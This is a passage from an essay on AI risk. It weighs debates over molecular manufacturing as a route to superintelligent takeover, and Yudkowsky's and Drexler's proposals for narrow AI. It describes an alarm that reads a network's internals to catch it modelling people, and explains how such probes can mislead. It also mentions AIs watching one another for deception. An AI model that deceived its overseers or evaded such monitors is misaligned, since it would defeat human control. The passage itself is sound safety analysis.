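Drexler still expects the process to be long. Engineers would first have to build systems out of many proteins, then use those to make better materials and devices, and repeat this for several generations. He thinks design will be the bottleneck at each stage, so the speed of progress will depend on AI, whereas dankrad and titotal expect it to depend on experiments. The history of protein design partly supports him, since progress was slow until AI arrived. But protein design could draw on an existing archive of data,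 which each new generation of materials would lack.

He also considers the whole subject less important than it seems. He thinks more depends on "general implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, deploy and adapt complicated systems on a large scale. Ordinary advances in robotics, manufacturing and automated research would also increase this capacity, with broadly similar consequences. A society that could quickly design and build almost anything would be transformed whether or not its machines were molecular.

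Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion about risk. The takeover story in their book deliberately avoids molecular manufacturing, and the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement says their argument doesn't depend on it. Refuting the molecular plan would therefore remove one especially fast route to catastrophe without weakening the rest of the case for worrying about superintelligence, and AlphaFold likewise adds little to that case.

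Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes making such arguments more precise by picking a specific technology, stating assumptions about the AI (such as how many copies run, how fast they are and what equipment they control), and then estimating how long development would take. Much of the disagreement about molecular machines comes from leaving those assumptions unstated. titotal mostly considers an AI working secretly through hired laboratories, while some of titotal's critics imagine a million superintelligences with a cooperative country at their disposal, so both sides could be right about the case they have in mind.

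### A narrow system that does not model people

If physical modelling is so powerful, perhaps people could get the benefits from a narrow system and avoid building a general one. Yudkowsky has considered a version of this. He wants someone to use AI for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In a discussion with Drexler, he suggested that the least dangerous way to do this would be with an AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and one application of it, and not about its programmers, other minds or the design of AI. If it started to think about those things, an alarm would sound and people would shut down the whole line of research. He thought this would probably still end in disaster, but preferred it to a group of AIs that watch one another for deception, since those would have to think about deception all the time.

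Drexler would instead use many focused systems for engineering design, planning and simulated attacks on the plans. People would use them to build strong physical defences before more dangerous AI arrived. Those defences would limit the effect of anything stronger systems planned.

AlphaFold illustrates the appeal of both proposals. It is superhuman at its task but has no model of its users, so nobody needs to worry that it will deceive them. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that abilities can't be separated this way for harder problems, because methods that solve the problems we want solved also solve others. His example is that no one can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones.

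Narrow AI systems that are good at one task are not always good at related ones. ECMWF's AIFS, for example, was excellent at forecasting cyclone tracks but very poor at forecasting cyclone strength.

But those systems stayed narrow because people had defined the task and collected the data. *AGI Ruin* argues that in nanotechnology, nobody can run a million failed attempts to build a molecular factory just to collect training data, so a system that succeeds must handle situations far from anything it trained on. It would have to decide which experiments to run, work out why one had failed and change the plan. Those abilities make up most of general scientific ability. Beyond design, someone has to build the equipment, prepare the samples and notice when an assistant has contaminated them, and it is hard to direct laboratory staff without a model of how people behave.

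People could supply these abilities themselves and use the AI only for prediction and design. Biologists already work this way with AlphaFold, and it is probably the safest arrangement for many problems. It is slower than handing the project to a general system, so a less careful developer who does that might finish first. Yudkowsky gives this in *AGI Ruin* as the reason safe, weak systems are not enough. The strength of his argument depends on how much slower this approach is and on whether governments or companies can agree to hold back general systems.

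The alarm would have to detect what a network represents by reading its internal activity, and such readings can mislead. For example, probes found signs of a pendulum's energy in untrained networks. An alarm with that fault would go off constantly, and one that missed a real signal would be worse. Leaving people out of the training data would be more dependable. That is easy for a structure predictor, which learns from molecules, but very hard for a model that learns chemistry from what chemists have written.

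Even if a narrow system worked perfectly, its owners would control whatever technology it designed. If that technology included machines powerful enough to stop every other AI project in the world, the danger from the AI would be smaller, but the people who controlled the machines would pose a greater danger than biological design tools do today.
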